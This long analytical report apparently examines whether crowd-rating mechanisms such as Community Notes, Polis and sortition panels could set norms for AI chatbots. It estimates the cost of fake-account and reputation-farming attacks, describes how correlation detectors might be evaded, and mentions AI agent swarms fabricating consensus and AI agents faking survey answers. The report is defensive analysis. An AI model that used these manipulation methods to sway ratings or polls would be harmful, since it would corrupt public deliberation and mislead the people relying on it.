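The figures of 7.4% and 50.3% are compatible because the first is the AI share of all notes written, averaged over seven months that began with almost no AI notes, while the second is the AI share of what readers saw during three weeks in May, after rapid growth. The counts also agree where they overlap. The R Street Institute counted 8,109 AI notes in February, and at an 18% success rate about 1,460 of them would have become visible. People wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, of which roughly 5,500 would have become visible.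 The AI share of visible notes would then be about 21%, close to the 23% in the tracker.

The real advantage of AI notes is probably a little smaller than the twofold gap in success rates. AI accounts can only submit notes that call a post misleading, while 17.6% of human notes say that a post is not misleading. Wack and Warren found that, under its August 2026 rules, X never showed these "not misleading" notes to the public. If the same rules applied earlier, leaving those notes out raises the human success rate to about 10.8%, and AI notes succeed about 1.7 times as often as the remaining human notes.

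AI writers are worse than human writers at judging when a post needs a correction. In about half of the unfavorable ratings on AI notes, raters said that the post didn't need a note, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI writer correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

AI accounts can't rate notes, so they have no position on the polarity axis. They can still influence it, because they write a growing share of the notes people rate. If they mostly wrote about scams, for example, new raters would have fewer chances to reveal their political disagreements.

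In a norms channel, AI systems would draft rules for AI, which people would then rate. If AI drafts passed twice as often as human ones, AI would need to write only a third of the proposals to supply half of the approved norms. Raters could still reject any draft, but they couldn't approve a rule that nobody had proposed. For example, a company's model might propose 20 ways to word a polite refusal but never a rule that the chatbot should tell users when a rival's product would suit them better.

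AI could still be very useful as an assistant. For example, it could draft a norm for a nurse who notices that a chatbot frightens patients but doesn't know how to turn the complaint into a norm. The nurse should then confirm that the draft addresses the problem. X moved in this direction in February 2026, when it announced that human writers would be able to refine AI notes. A norms channel should also label AI drafts with the model and its operator, and reserve part of each rater's queue for proposals that people wrote themselves.

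### Whether the axis has moved

No published study seems to have followed the Community Notes axis year by year, but two papers cover shorter periods. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* tracks raters' positions month by month. Among people who rated both before and after the switch to bridging, the distributions of positions in the two periods never differed by more than nine percentage points.

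*Auditing the Auditors* compares raters before and after a rollout in late 2022. Among raters on the minority side, the average distance from zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41, though the margins of error overlap. Some of these raters moved toward the center and others crossed to the opposite side. The study also separates long-standing raters from newcomers, which helps to distinguish changes in how people rated from changes in who was rating.

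Positions from different dates are hard to compare because the zero point and scale can change each time the model is refitted. If enough other people joined, a rater's position could move from 0.52 to 0.41 even though they rated the same way as before.

X's public data would allow a better test. Researchers could fit the model separately to each three months of ratings, then line up the axes from neighboring periods using the people who rated in both. A large change in the order of these people along the axis would show that it no longer separated them in the same way. The test would miss a change in which all the returning raters moved in the same direction.

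The researchers could then look for what caused the axis to turn. If it turned only when they included newcomers, the likely cause would be the change in the crowd. If it stopped turning when they gave every subject equal weight, changes in the news would be a better explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues found that health was a prominent subject of notes in 2021 and 2022, and that war took a larger share from late 2023. The researchers could also score the same notes using each period's axis and count how many would pass in one period but fail in another.

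The data for such a test are getting harder to get. X offers only its newest release, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that the number of usable ratings fell from about 213 million in mid-June 2026 to 56 million three weeks later. Mohammadi and colleagues have published monthly records, up to January 2025, of how often each contributor found another's notes helpful. Researchers could use these to check whether the camps changed, but not to work out how individual notes would have scored. A company that opens a norms channel should archive every release.

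### Changed minds or a changed crowd

A sudden rise in support for a norm can mean that people have changed their minds or that different people are taking part. In *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) tried to distinguish the two in Austin, Texas.

On May 1, 2020, Austin opened a website where residents could redistribute money among 11 city services. They couldn't cut any service by more than 5%, and the total had to balance. On May 25, police officers in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. Daily responses increased from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000. Support for cutting the police budget rose from 43% in the first four weeks to 93% in the following week or so.

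The share of respondents aged 18 to 24 rose from 3% to 30%, and the share who rented rose from 36% to 66%. Gelauff and Goel reweighted the responses to match the city's population by age, home ownership or race. A large shift remained, so the arrival of more young people and renters couldn't explain it. But reweighting by age can't correct the results if young people who were angry at the police were more likely to respond than other young people.

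The researchers next sorted respondents into three clusters by their budget choices. The cluster least willing to cut police funding dominated the early responses, while later responses were more evenly split among the three. In 14 other public budget votes, the mix of clusters stayed fairly steady throughout. Austin's jump was therefore unusual, but the comparison doesn't show what caused it.

The best evidence came a year later, when the city repeated the exercise with 1,525 respondents. They resembled the people who had responded before Floyd's death, but 33% wanted a significant cut in police funding, up from 12%. In a follow-up survey of 204 volunteers, 40% said they now wanted a smaller police force than they had wanted a year or two earlier, and 25% now wanted a larger one. Gelauff and Goel conclude that opinions really had changed.

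That conclusion seems right, but the 93% didn't last. In 2021, 45% wanted a cut, barely above the original 43%, while support for an increase had risen to 41%. The comparison is imperfect because the city had already reduced the police budget and the new survey no longer required a balanced total. Still, opinion had apparently moved toward both extremes. Turnout probably explains much of the 93% peak.

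Two of the three clusters in 2020 favored cutting police funding but disagreed about taxes and fees. If the third cluster had not taken part, a bridging rule might not have prevented a mistake, because the software could have treated the other two as the opposed sides and counted their shared support for police cuts as agreement across the divide.

Gelauff and Goel recommend following a panel of the same people for several years, which a company could do alongside an open channel. Suppose support for letting a chatbot give medical advice rises from 40% to 60%, and half of the current raters are new. If support went from 40% to 45% among returning raters and is 75% among newcomers, the rise would have been only five points without the newcomers. Their views count too, but the company should find out why they joined before it treats the rise as a change in public opinion. It would also have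 to replace panel members who drop out with people who had given similar answers, or the panel's makeup would change too.

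## Manipulation and the slow building of reputation

Sometimes the mix of participants changes because someone is adding accounts to sway the results. A drug company might want chatbots to recommend its products, or a government might want them to describe a war its way. In a scheduled round, an attacker has only a few weeks to add participants and may see no results until voting ends. In a continuously open channel, the attacker can study the published rules, see how their ratings affect scores, and try again the next month if they fail.

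Manipulators can also use reputation farming, which means behaving well in a rating system for a long time to gain influence and misuse it later. This doesn't work in a single round, because participants don't build up a record.

### How raters gain and lose influence

Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes* describes the 2022 entry rules. Contributors needed an account at least six months old, no recent rule violations and a verified phone number from a trusted US carrier. To write notes, they needed a rating impact of five, and they could temporarily lose that right if others repeatedly rated their notes Not Helpful.

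A separate record determines whether a person's ratings count in the final scoring. The September 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* requires at least ten ratings, and about two-thirds of a rater's eligible ratings must match the status that the notes eventually receive. A rating is eligible only if the contributor makes it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first gets a status, so nobody can build a record by copying known answers.

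A rater who marks a note helpful when other raters widely consider it abusive loses credit for ten correct ratings. Suppose 24 of a rater's 30 eligible ratings are correct, for a score of 0.80. Endorsing one abusive note lowers that score to (24 − 10) / 30, or 0.47. The minimum is 0.66, so the software leaves all of that person's ratings out of the final scoring.

These rules protect well against spam. Someone who creates 50 accounts this afternoon can't use them for six months, and accounts that vote at random will soon fall below the minimum. But an attacker who rates honestly on every subject except one can keep an excellent record. A rater with 270 matches out of 300 could be wrong 109 times in a row before dropping below 0.66.

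In Community Notes, a rater's record measures agreement with the system's own decisions. If a coordinated group gets a bad note to Helpful status, its early ratings count as correct. If it keeps a good note from getting any status, those ratings don't count at all. So manipulation lowers a rater's score mainly when it fails. A norms channel could avoid this by judging raters partly against decisions they can't influence, such as those of a randomly selected panel.

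### How few ratings can lift a note

Selvam and colleagues used an offline copy of X's data from January 2025 to test whether a group could fake agreement between opposed sides. Their 100 simulated accounts each rated 100 existing notes in ways meant to suggest different viewpoints. The model placed the accounts from about −0.4 to 0.4 on the polarity axis, so accounts controlled by one attacker resembled those of people who often disagree.

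The researchers then took notes less than two weeks old and estimated how many extra ratings each would need to reach the Helpful threshold of 0.40. They did this once with raters limited to the positions their accounts had reached and once with raters from the wider range of −1 to 1:

| Notes with an intercept below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift, narrower range | Share, wider range |
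|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the Not Helpful threshold in this test) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the Helpful threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's summary says that attackers could lift "up to 10.7%" of lower-quality notes. The 7.0% figure is closer to what the researchers demonstrated, because the simulated accounts never reached the outer positions that the higher figure assumes. "Lower-quality" means only that a note scored below the median, so some of these notes may have been accurate. According to Selvam and colleagues, a handful of hostile ratings could also push many Helpful notes below the threshold.

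In unusual cases, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. The model fits a line through the ratings, and one extreme rating can tilt the line so that its estimate for the middle of the axis rises. A reviewer who looks only for suspicious "helpful" ratings could miss this.

These results cover the core model without X's other defenses, and they assume that nobody else rates the note after the attack. On X, displaying a note attracts new ratings, which may soon cause a bad note to be removed from display. A proposed norm might attract less attention when it passes, but the company would usually have months to examine the votes before an AI model followed it.

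### What the accounts cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30.50. This covers ten accounts, at $3 each for a month of phone service and five cents of labor per rating. The estimate leaves out the work of building the accounts' rating records. At the same wage, 100 earlier ratings per account would add $50, and keeping the phone numbers for six months instead of one would add $150, bringing the total to only about $230.

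Attackers can reuse the same accounts on more than one item until someone catches them, which lowers the cost of each attack. Phone service for Tang's hypothetical 5,000 AI accounts would cost about $90,000 over six months. A campaign group might find that expensive for influencing a note on one post but cheap for influencing a norm that shapes a chatbot's answers to millions of people.

AI may also reduce the cost of slowly building a reputation. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), with Tang among the many co-authors, warn that groups of AI agents could coordinate by themselves, join communities and fabricate consensus. A person who has to rate notes honestly for six months may get bored or want more money, but an agent can continue for little more than its running costs. Phone checks would still limit the number of accounts, and Selvam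 and colleagues note that no Community Notes product has a public interface for submitting ratings automatically.

### What happens when bad raters are common

Silencing one side of a debate is a larger task than promoting one weak note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this larger task with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. The study assigned each note a true level of helpfulness, ran X's public algorithm on the simulated ratings, and counted the notes that were helpful enough to appear but didn't.

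Even in the baseline, where every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. It missed only 1.3% in a smaller test where each rater rated every note, so much of the problem seems to come from having too few ratings.

Truong and colleagues then added raters who voted down notes they considered good enough to publish and rated everything else honestly. When these raters made up about 12% of the crowd, every note the system published was unhelpful. The raters didn't need to coordinate to cause this.

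The filter on raters' records worked well while bad raters were fairly rare. At about 12%, there were enough of them to change which notes got a status, so their own records began to look normal. A reputation rule that compares people with the crowd can't identify bad raters once they have changed the crowd's verdict.

In another test, the bad raters attacked only helpful notes from one side of the polarity axis. Once these raters made up about 20% of the crowd, almost none of the targeted notes appeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. The share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%. It was lower when honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side.

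The simulation may exaggerate the danger, because its bad raters knew exactly which notes deserved to be published. It also doesn't model time, so it can't show whether people could build good records for a year and then act together without anyone noticing. But the bad raters who attacked only one side behaved much as reputation farmers would, since they rated everything else honestly.

The numbers are consistent with those from Selvam and colleagues. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, so if 5% to 20% of raters were bad, they would supply about 5 to 18 of those ratings. An attacker needs few accounts to attack one item because each item has few ratings, but needs many more to suppress a whole category because they have to reach every item in it.

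A channel with fewer raters is therefore much cheaper to manipulate. X had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, and matching 5% of them would take about 58,000 accounts, costing more than $170,000 a month in phone service. A norms channel with 2,000 raters would be vulnerable to 100 accounts, costing a total of $300 a month. Even a channel that starts honestly might be easy to capture in its first year.

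### Two campaigns on X

CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) also offers evidence that people have tried to manipulate real notes. It describes an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center into Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025, the channel's matching X account posted that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a phone call. A note disputing this gained Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and the note lost that status after about 24 hours.

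The Tow Center found at least 20 other cases in which Shadow of Ezra or a second channel made similar requests. This is strong evidence of attempted manipulation but weaker evidence that it worked, because many notes lose Helpful status through ordinary polarized rating, and the Tow Center didn't count how many subscribers were eligible to rate or did so.

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes how, during the 2024 British election, five accounts tried to protect 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others linked to the Conservative Party. The accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. The posts seem to have lost visible notes more often than usual.

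Indicator could not determine who ran the accounts. Some of their attempts failed, and some of their objections were correct, so a note's disappearance doesn't by itself mean that the public lost accurate information. Still, the case makes it more plausible that a few committed people can affect a contested note. Indicator suggests it may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

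Neither campaign was reputation farming. Two of the five British accounts were active almost only during the election, and Shadow of Ezra relied on asking a large audience to act at once. Nobody has publicly documented a group that slowly built good standing on Community Notes in order to misuse it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a group that did this well would look like honest raters until the attack, and perhaps afterward.

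### Discounting ratings that move together

X has long looked for groups of raters who act together. In May 2025, it also began looking for coordination between note writers and raters. According to an X statement quoted by Social Media Today, the software stops ratings with unusual correlations from helping a note become Helpful. Selvam and colleagues explain that the system can drop such ratings completely or recalculate scores without them to see which notes change.

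This defense is most useful against accounts that an attacker uses repeatedly. Two strangers may agree on one note by chance, but ten accounts that repeatedly vote the same way on the same notes form a pattern. The five British accounts, with their matching text and nearly uniform votes, look like the kind of group this defense should catch.

A crowd recruited on Telegram is harder to detect. If 300 subscribers each rate one note and never rate together again, they leave little history to compare. An attacker can also use each account less often and have some accounts disagree on unimportant items. Selvam and colleagues expect that avoiding detection over a long period would require more accounts and more sophisticated behavior, which makes an attack harder but not impossible.

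Honest people can also look coordinated. Suppose 40 nurses at one hospital join a norms channel and consistently vote against rules that make a chatbot sound too certain about medicine. Their votes are highly correlated because they have seen the same problems at work. Software that discounted those votes would ignore some of the people who know most about the subject. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) tests a detection method by adding simulated attacks to Amazon review data. It warns that a positive result does not establish intent or wrongdoing, and recommends independent evidence and human review instead of automatic punishment.

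X also has two simpler safeguards. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low must collect more ratings. This makes it harder to reuse a few accounts on thousands of notes, but in a channel with 2,000 raters the rule would exclude only two people. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the axis. The attack that Selvam and colleagues simulated already places accounts on both sides, so this requirement makes it only slightly harder.

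### Checking with raters the attacker can't choose

An attacker usually needs particular accounts to rate a particular note. Selvam and colleagues propose making that difficult by comparing the note's ordinary score with one from a random sample of raters. If only one account in 100 could affect the sampled score, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to expect ten of them in the sample. The cost would rise from $30.50 to about $3,000.

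X uses a version of this check. Some contributors rate a note because they came across it, while others rate it in response to a notification or a feed of notes that need help. X recalculates the score using only the ratings it asked for through notifications and the feed. If the result differs too much from the ordinary score, the note can't become Helpful.

The check works only if X decides whom to ask and enough of those people answer. If true support is 70%, a sample of ten answers will typically be off by about 14 percentage points by chance. With 100 answers, the typical error falls to about five points. A company with a small sample therefore has to either tolerate large gaps, which could conceal manipulation, or block many honest proposals.

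Even when invitations are random, an attacker can gain influence by responding more often than honest contributors. If an attacker controlled 1% of the eligible accounts and always responded, while only one honest contributor in 20 did, the attacker would supply about 17% of the answers. The company could reduce this problem by paying people to respond and sending reminders, but it would also have to check that the accounts belonged to different people.

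An attacker could also weaken the check by reusing a large set of farmed accounts. The $3,000 estimate is for one note, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts could expect about ten of them in the sample for every later note as well. Random invitations would send different accounts to different notes, so the correlation detector would also have less of a pattern to find.

The check doesn't protect good notes from hostile votes either, because it can only stop a note from becoming Helpful. A norms channel should compare the two scores in both directions. If a proposal did well among invited raters but failed in the open vote, the company could hold it for the next panel instead of dropping it.

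The company could also survey a sample of the general public from outside the channel. Farmed accounts would have no advantage there, and the answers would show whether the channel's regular raters had become unusual compared with the public. This would cost more, so the company might do it only for norms that were close to adoption or important enough to attract an attack.

### Whether a round is harder to corrupt

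A scheduled round can be even cheaper to manipulate if its organizers recruit people through an online survey company, as Anthropic did in 2023. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that AI agents can complete online surveys with consistent answers and a believable identity. In seven national polls before the 2024 US election, adding 10 to 52 fake responses would have reversed the predicted winner. At five cents each, those responses would have cost between 50 cents and $2.60, though getting fake participants into a survey company's pool would probably cost more.

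Such a small number of answers was enough because the polls were nearly tied, but a consultation on a contested norm may be just as close. If 530 people support a proposal and 470 oppose it, 61 fake votes against it, costing about $3 in total, would reverse the result.

Such an attack is possible, but fake answers aren't necessarily common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study of 12 survey companies in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses contained text that a person probably hadn't written, but the study also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th company. The survey company Prolific created the detection tool and funded the research, so it has an interest in the result. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that warnings about AI contamination overstate the threat and mix up different risks. One of them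 works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal PNAS rejected their reply. The difference between companies still matters for anyone planning a consultation, because a round may be only as secure as the company that recruits its participants.

Drawing names from an official population register is much safer. Suppose a company sends 2,000 letters to fill 100 places in a country with ten million adults. An organization with 1,000 loyal members, all of whom would accept, has less than a one-in-five chance that even one of them gets a letter. Creating more online accounts wouldn't improve its chances.

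People who do receive a letter can still lie about themselves to improve their chances. For example, 400 people might volunteer for the 100 places, ten of which the company reserves for people who distrust chatbots. If only 12 volunteers say they distrust chatbots, one of the other 388 could raise their chance of selection from 23% to 77% by falsely saying the same.

The advantage can be larger when several quotas overlap. Some selection rules make the lowest chance of selection as high as possible. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that under such a rule, a volunteer who guesses which rare traits the panel needs can raise their own chance to 100%. One remedy is to keep the highest chance of selection as low as possible. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes another rule and proves that, under certain assumptions, it limits manipulation by groups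 as well as any rule can.

This creates a problem for the panels that Fishkin's standard requires. A company can check someone's age or address against a register, but it can't check whether they really distrust chatbots. Selecting members by attitude makes a panel more representative when people answer honestly, but it also lets people manipulate the panel by lying. The company could reduce the incentive to lie by asking about attitudes before it reveals which groups are in short supply.

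The published estimates show how much the method of recruitment matters:

| Target | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| One note, using the core Community Notes model | $30.50 | Ten accounts for a month and their ratings |
| One note, if one account in 100 can affect the result | About $3,000 | About 1,000 accounts for a month |
| A nearly tied online poll | $0.50 to $2.60 | 10 to 52 AI-written responses |

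No comparable estimate exists for a panel drawn from a population register. An attacker would probably have to bribe members after they were selected or influence the experts who brief them, which is riskier than buying phone numbers.

In the combined design, an attacker who captured the open channel could put a bad proposal in front of the panel but couldn't make the panel adopt it. Keeping a good proposal off the panel's list would be more effective, because the panel might never learn that it existed. The company could therefore add to the list a few randomly chosen proposals that failed, along with any whose scores dropped suddenly.

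The company could also test its defenses with its own reputation farms. An independent team would run accounts for a year, have them attack harmless test proposals, and record how many the software caught, which no published study has measured. The company would need to tell participants that such tests take place and remove the test ratings before they affected a real norm. At $3 a month each, phone numbers for 200 accounts would cost about $7,200 a year.

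## How order, exposure and late arrival shape an open Polis conversation

Even if everyone in an open channel is honest, the result can depend on who arrives first and which proposals each person sees. Two people who visit the same Polis conversation a week apart may vote on mostly different statements.

The best evidence comes from Gelauff, who searched the web for public Polis data and obtained usable records of 271 conversations. The main analysis covers 119 of them, with about 6.5 million votes.

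### How Polis chooses the next statement

Polis picks each participant's next statement partly at random, and Gelauff gives the formula from the source code that makes some statements more likely to come up than others:

priority = [(1 − p) × a × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes on the statement so far. The agreement rate, a, is (agrees + 1) / (S + 2), and the pass rate, p, is (passes + 1) / (S + 2). The statement's extremity, E, is its distance from the center of the opinion map and is high for statements that separate the groups. A statement with twice the priority of another is twice as likely to come up next.

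The last term is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen. With extremity set to zero, the formula gives these priorities:

| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06 |
| Ten agree | 6.35 |
| Five agree, five disagree | 1.89 |
| Ten disagree | 0.05 |
| Ten pass | 0.0004 |

After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposes. After 30 votes, the ratio is 961. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, any participant might still see any accepted statement at any time. But a statement that starts badly gets few chances to recover, whereas the many extra votes that follow a lucky start will usually correct the early result.

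Passes hurt a statement even more. If the first five voters all pass, its priority falls to about 1/500 of a new statement's. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats passes as a sign of unclear or irrelevant wording, but mentions a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinions because the language is technical. Such passes could be a serious problem for AI norms. For example, most people might pass on a proposal about what a model should do when a web page contains hidden instructions, even though it could protect them from fraud.

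The formula also uses overall agreement, whereas group-informed consensus multiplies the agreement of each group. Suppose 100 people have voted, 80 from one group and 20 from the other. One proposal has the support of 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, and a second has 70% support in both. The second wins on group-informed consensus, by 0.47 to 0.12. But the first gets about 12% more priority if both have the same extremity, and its extremity would probably widen that gap. Polis would therefore show people the one-sided proposal more often than the one with support in both groups, which is the kind it is supposed to find.

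Early visitors have the most influence on these priorities. In the largest conversation in the data, which the German political movement Aufstehen held in 2018, 26% of the votes came in the first 24 hours. If a norms channel opened with publicity in one party's newspapers, that party's supporters could push the other side's proposals down the queue before the other side arrived.

Polis began using this formula in January 2018. Before then, including in the 2015 conversation about Uber, every statement was equally likely to come up. A software fault made the choice uniform again from March 2025 to July 2026, so a norms channel open since 2024 would have collected votes with the formula, then without it, then with it again. Gelauff suggests using the fault as a natural experiment on the effects of favoring popular statements, if researchers can work out which conversations it affected.

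### How little each person sees

In 64 open-ended conversations, where the list of statements kept growing, the median participant answered 15% of the available statements in a first session. The figure was 93% in 48 "exhaustible" conversations, which had fewer statements to vote on. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because Gelauff calls a conversation exhaustible when participants tended to answer most of the available statements.

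People did a similar amount of work in both kinds of conversation, though. They cast a median of 27 votes in the open-ended conversations and 33 in the exhaustible ones, and spent a median of 226 seconds in both. Across all the conversations, those with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per person. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would add about 14% to each person's votes, so adding proposals mostly means that each one gets a smaller share of people's attention.

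When each person votes on fewer statements, Polis also has less data on how opinions are related. If each person votes on a random 15% of the statements, only about 2% of people will have voted on both statements in any given pair. If each person votes on 93%, about 86% will have. Polis needs these overlaps to work out who tends to agree with whom.

About 8.5% of participants returned for a second session, half of them within 15 hours, so someone who votes in the first week will rarely judge a statement from the third. The true return rate may be higher, because Polis usually recognizes people by a browser cookie. A person who voted in January and came back in June on a new phone would look like two people, and in a permanent channel their opinions could be counted twice.

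### Why late proposals start behind

Small and colleagues, who built Polis, acknowledge that conversations "remain sensitive to the time ordering of participants' involvement." Early statements get more votes, even though Polis favors new ones when choosing which to show.

Suppose a norms channel opens with 30 proposals and gains two a day. Ten people visit each day, and each votes on 27 proposals. If every proposal is equally likely to come up, an original one will have about 440 votes after a year. One added mid-year will have about 90, and one added a month before the end about 11. By then the list will contain 760 proposals, and each visitor will vote on less than 4% of them. The bonus for new statements would narrow the gap between old and new proposals, but the total number of votes would stay the same.

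The scoring also puts proposals with few votes at a disadvantage. If 95 out of 100 people in each of two groups agree with an old proposal, its group-informed consensus is about 0.89. A new proposal with four votes from each group, all in favor, scores only 0.69. It would need 16 unanimous votes from each group to overtake the old one. This caution about small samples is sensible, but a late proposal has to get those votes from people who have hundreds of other proposals to judge.

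Late visitors can have less influence too. According to The Computational Democracy Project, the seven-vote minimum for appearing on the opinion map is lower when fewer statements are available. Five votes would therefore put someone on the map on the first morning, if there were only five statements, but not a year later if there were 700. At least a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session.

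The map can misplace people who have cast few votes. Small and colleagues point out that Polis's correction for unanswered statements can move these people too far from the center, because the software tends to show them the most divisive statements first. A newcomer may therefore look more extreme than they would after 50 votes.

A proposal can also arrive late because someone improved its wording. A convener who wants to fix a statement has to reject it and submit a new one, which starts with no votes from other people. Polis then ignores the votes on the rejected version. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that conveners later rejected, and 89% of them came from people who hadn't written the statement. For AI norms, where a small change in wording can alter what a model does, people should have to vote again. But the company should record which proposal replaced which, and tell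 those who voted on the old version.

### Groups that depend on their history

Polis starts each recalculation from the previous map and group centers. This saves computing time and keeps the map stable, but it can also preserve a division into groups that no longer fits the votes well.

Suppose four equal blocs of people sit at the corners of a rectangle on the map. Left and right disagree about privacy, and top and bottom disagree about safety warnings. The rectangle is wider than it is tall, so dividing people by privacy gives tighter groups. But if an early argument about warnings has left one group center at the top and the other at the bottom, everyone is already nearest to their own group's center, so the method keeps the division by warnings. A norm that only privacy supporters like could then appear to have support in both groups.

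Gelauff tested how much this history mattered by regrouping people from the final votes, with the other settings unchanged. The number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in nine. Polis had reported five groups in three conversations, while regrouping produced five in 12. The software's random starting point explains little of the change, since runs with different starting points gave identical results in 97.8% of cases.

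This is good evidence that the reported groups depend on more than the final votes. It doesn't establish which version is better, and Gelauff doesn't claim that the fresh one is. The test also can't separate the effect of the old centers from the effect of Polis's rule against changing the number of groups too quickly. Still, a different number of groups can change which norms rank highest.

Outsiders can't easily check the groups either. The public data include the final state but no earlier ones, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from them. An AI company that used Polis to justify a norm would need to save every intermediate state so that critics could check its groups.

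### What a few votes per person can guarantee

Halpern and colleagues asked whether software can still give every large like-minded group a voice, a property called justified representation, when each person votes on only some of the statements.

The difficulty appears even with three proposals. Suppose half of the participants support only proposal A, and the other half support both B and C. A summary with room for two proposals has to include A, because choosing B and C would leave half the participants without a proposal they support. But each proposal has 50% support, so their separate vote counts are identical. The software has to ask the same people about two of the proposals to find out whether they share supporters.

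A set of 1,000 proposals contains almost 500,000 pairs, and software that fixes its questions in advance will waste most of them on pairs that don't matter. Longer summaries make this problem worse, because the software may have to compare many proposals at once. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some summary lengths, doubling the number of statements multiplies the number of participants needed by at least about 2,000.

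Software that adapts its questions to earlier answers needs far fewer people. One such method starts with a provisional summary, asks new arrivals about it and some other statements, and swaps one of those statements into the summary when that would represent people better. The number of participants it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

An improved version of the method, tested on 13 Polis datasets with 20 votes per person, reached the level that guarantees fair representation in 83% of cases. The real participants had left most statements unanswered, so the researchers filled in the missing votes with predictions, which may have made opinions look more orderly than they were. They also removed statements with more than 60% approval because these made the task too easy, although these are the statements a norms channel would need to find.

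Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, instead wanted to choose eight statements so that as many people as possible would approve of at least one. On 18 Polis datasets, again with missing votes filled in, 20 votes per person gave 85% to 95% of the score that complete information would give. When they made 10% of the answers wrong, as if people had misread or misclicked, this share fell to between 70% and 80%.

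These tests are more encouraging than the proofs. Lindeboom and colleagues calculate that one of their methods could guarantee a good result for the Uber conversation only if each participant answered about 700 million sets of 20 statements. Ten sets would have covered all 197 statements in the conversation, so the guarantee has no practical use there.

Halpern and colleagues assume that all the statements are there from the beginning, which is the main problem for a permanent channel. They say their method can handle a growing list, but it can't guarantee fair treatment of late statements that too few people have voted on. They suggest a deadline for submissions, which is one of the things a continuous channel is meant to avoid.

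A drawback of adapting the questions is that early voters influence what later voters see, which an attacker could exploit by arriving first.

Grossi considers how to choose what each person sees an unsolved problem. Some platforms, such as LiquidFeedback, show everyone the same ranked list, while Polis shows different people different statements. With either approach, researchers have not yet agreed on how to define a goal such as giving neglected ideas a fair chance.

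### From 11 days to several years

The median voting period in Gelauff's data was 11 days, and the longest was 52. Only 13 of the 119 conversations ran for more than 30 days. The study left out 50 others because they had no single clear voting period, and these may include the conversations most like a permanent channel. It also trimmed votes that came in after the main event. Without that step, a few stray votes would have made 24 conversations appear to last more than 1,000 days.

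These choices make sense in a study of single events, but they make the results weak evidence about a conversation that stays open for years. People will probably still cast a few dozen votes per visit, since that number hardly changed with the length of the list. The return rate could be quite different. In Community Notes, where people have accounts, 44% of those who began writing notes in late 2024 were still active six months later. Note writers are unusually committed, but the comparison suggests that short events and weak logins may partly explain the 8.5% return rate. The effect of several years of regrouping from old centers is harder to guess.

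### Giving late proposals a fair hearing

The simplest remedy is to invite early voters back. In 2021, Small and colleagues proposed an optional daily email about new statements. If 1,000 people voted in a channel's first month, only about 85 would return without a reminder at the rate in these data. A company could email all 1,000 every few months with 20 late proposals to judge. Those who responded might be the most opinionated, but the company could check whether their earlier votes differed from everyone else's. It would need user accounts to do this, which would make joining less convenient and less anonymous.

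A company could also retire a proposal once it had 100 votes from each group. The software would stop showing it but keep its score, which would free votes for newer proposals. Opinions change, so the company should retest retired proposals each year on a random sample of participants. It should also have everyone vote on the same ten or so proposals, to place newcomers and early voters on the same map.

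Gelauff recommends that conveners do their own analysis after a conversation ends. A permanent channel has no end, so the company would have to pick dates for this analysis. It could regroup participants every three months, starting from many random points and keeping the grouping that fits best. The groups might then change suddenly, and a norm could lose its standing without any new votes. To avoid this, the company could keep a norm in place if it passes under either the old or the new groups, and also send it to the next panel if it passes under only one.

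The most thorough change would be to group proposals into monthly batches. The channel would accept proposals every day but hold them until the end of the month, and visitors the next month would vote only on that batch. In the example with two new proposals and ten visitors a day, each batch would contain about 60 proposals. Someone who cast 27 votes would judge 45% of them, and each proposal would get about 135 votes whether it arrived on the first day or the last. The list would also be complete before voting began, as Halpern and colleagues require. But proposals would wait an average of two weeks for voting to start and another month for a result, and campaigners would once again have a date to organize around.

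## Who controls the mechanism: X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Under a bridging rule, the company does not choose individual notes, but it still owns the software that applies the rule. X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube have each built, and each run, a notes program with such a rule. The programs differ mainly in how much outsiders can check.

| | X | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
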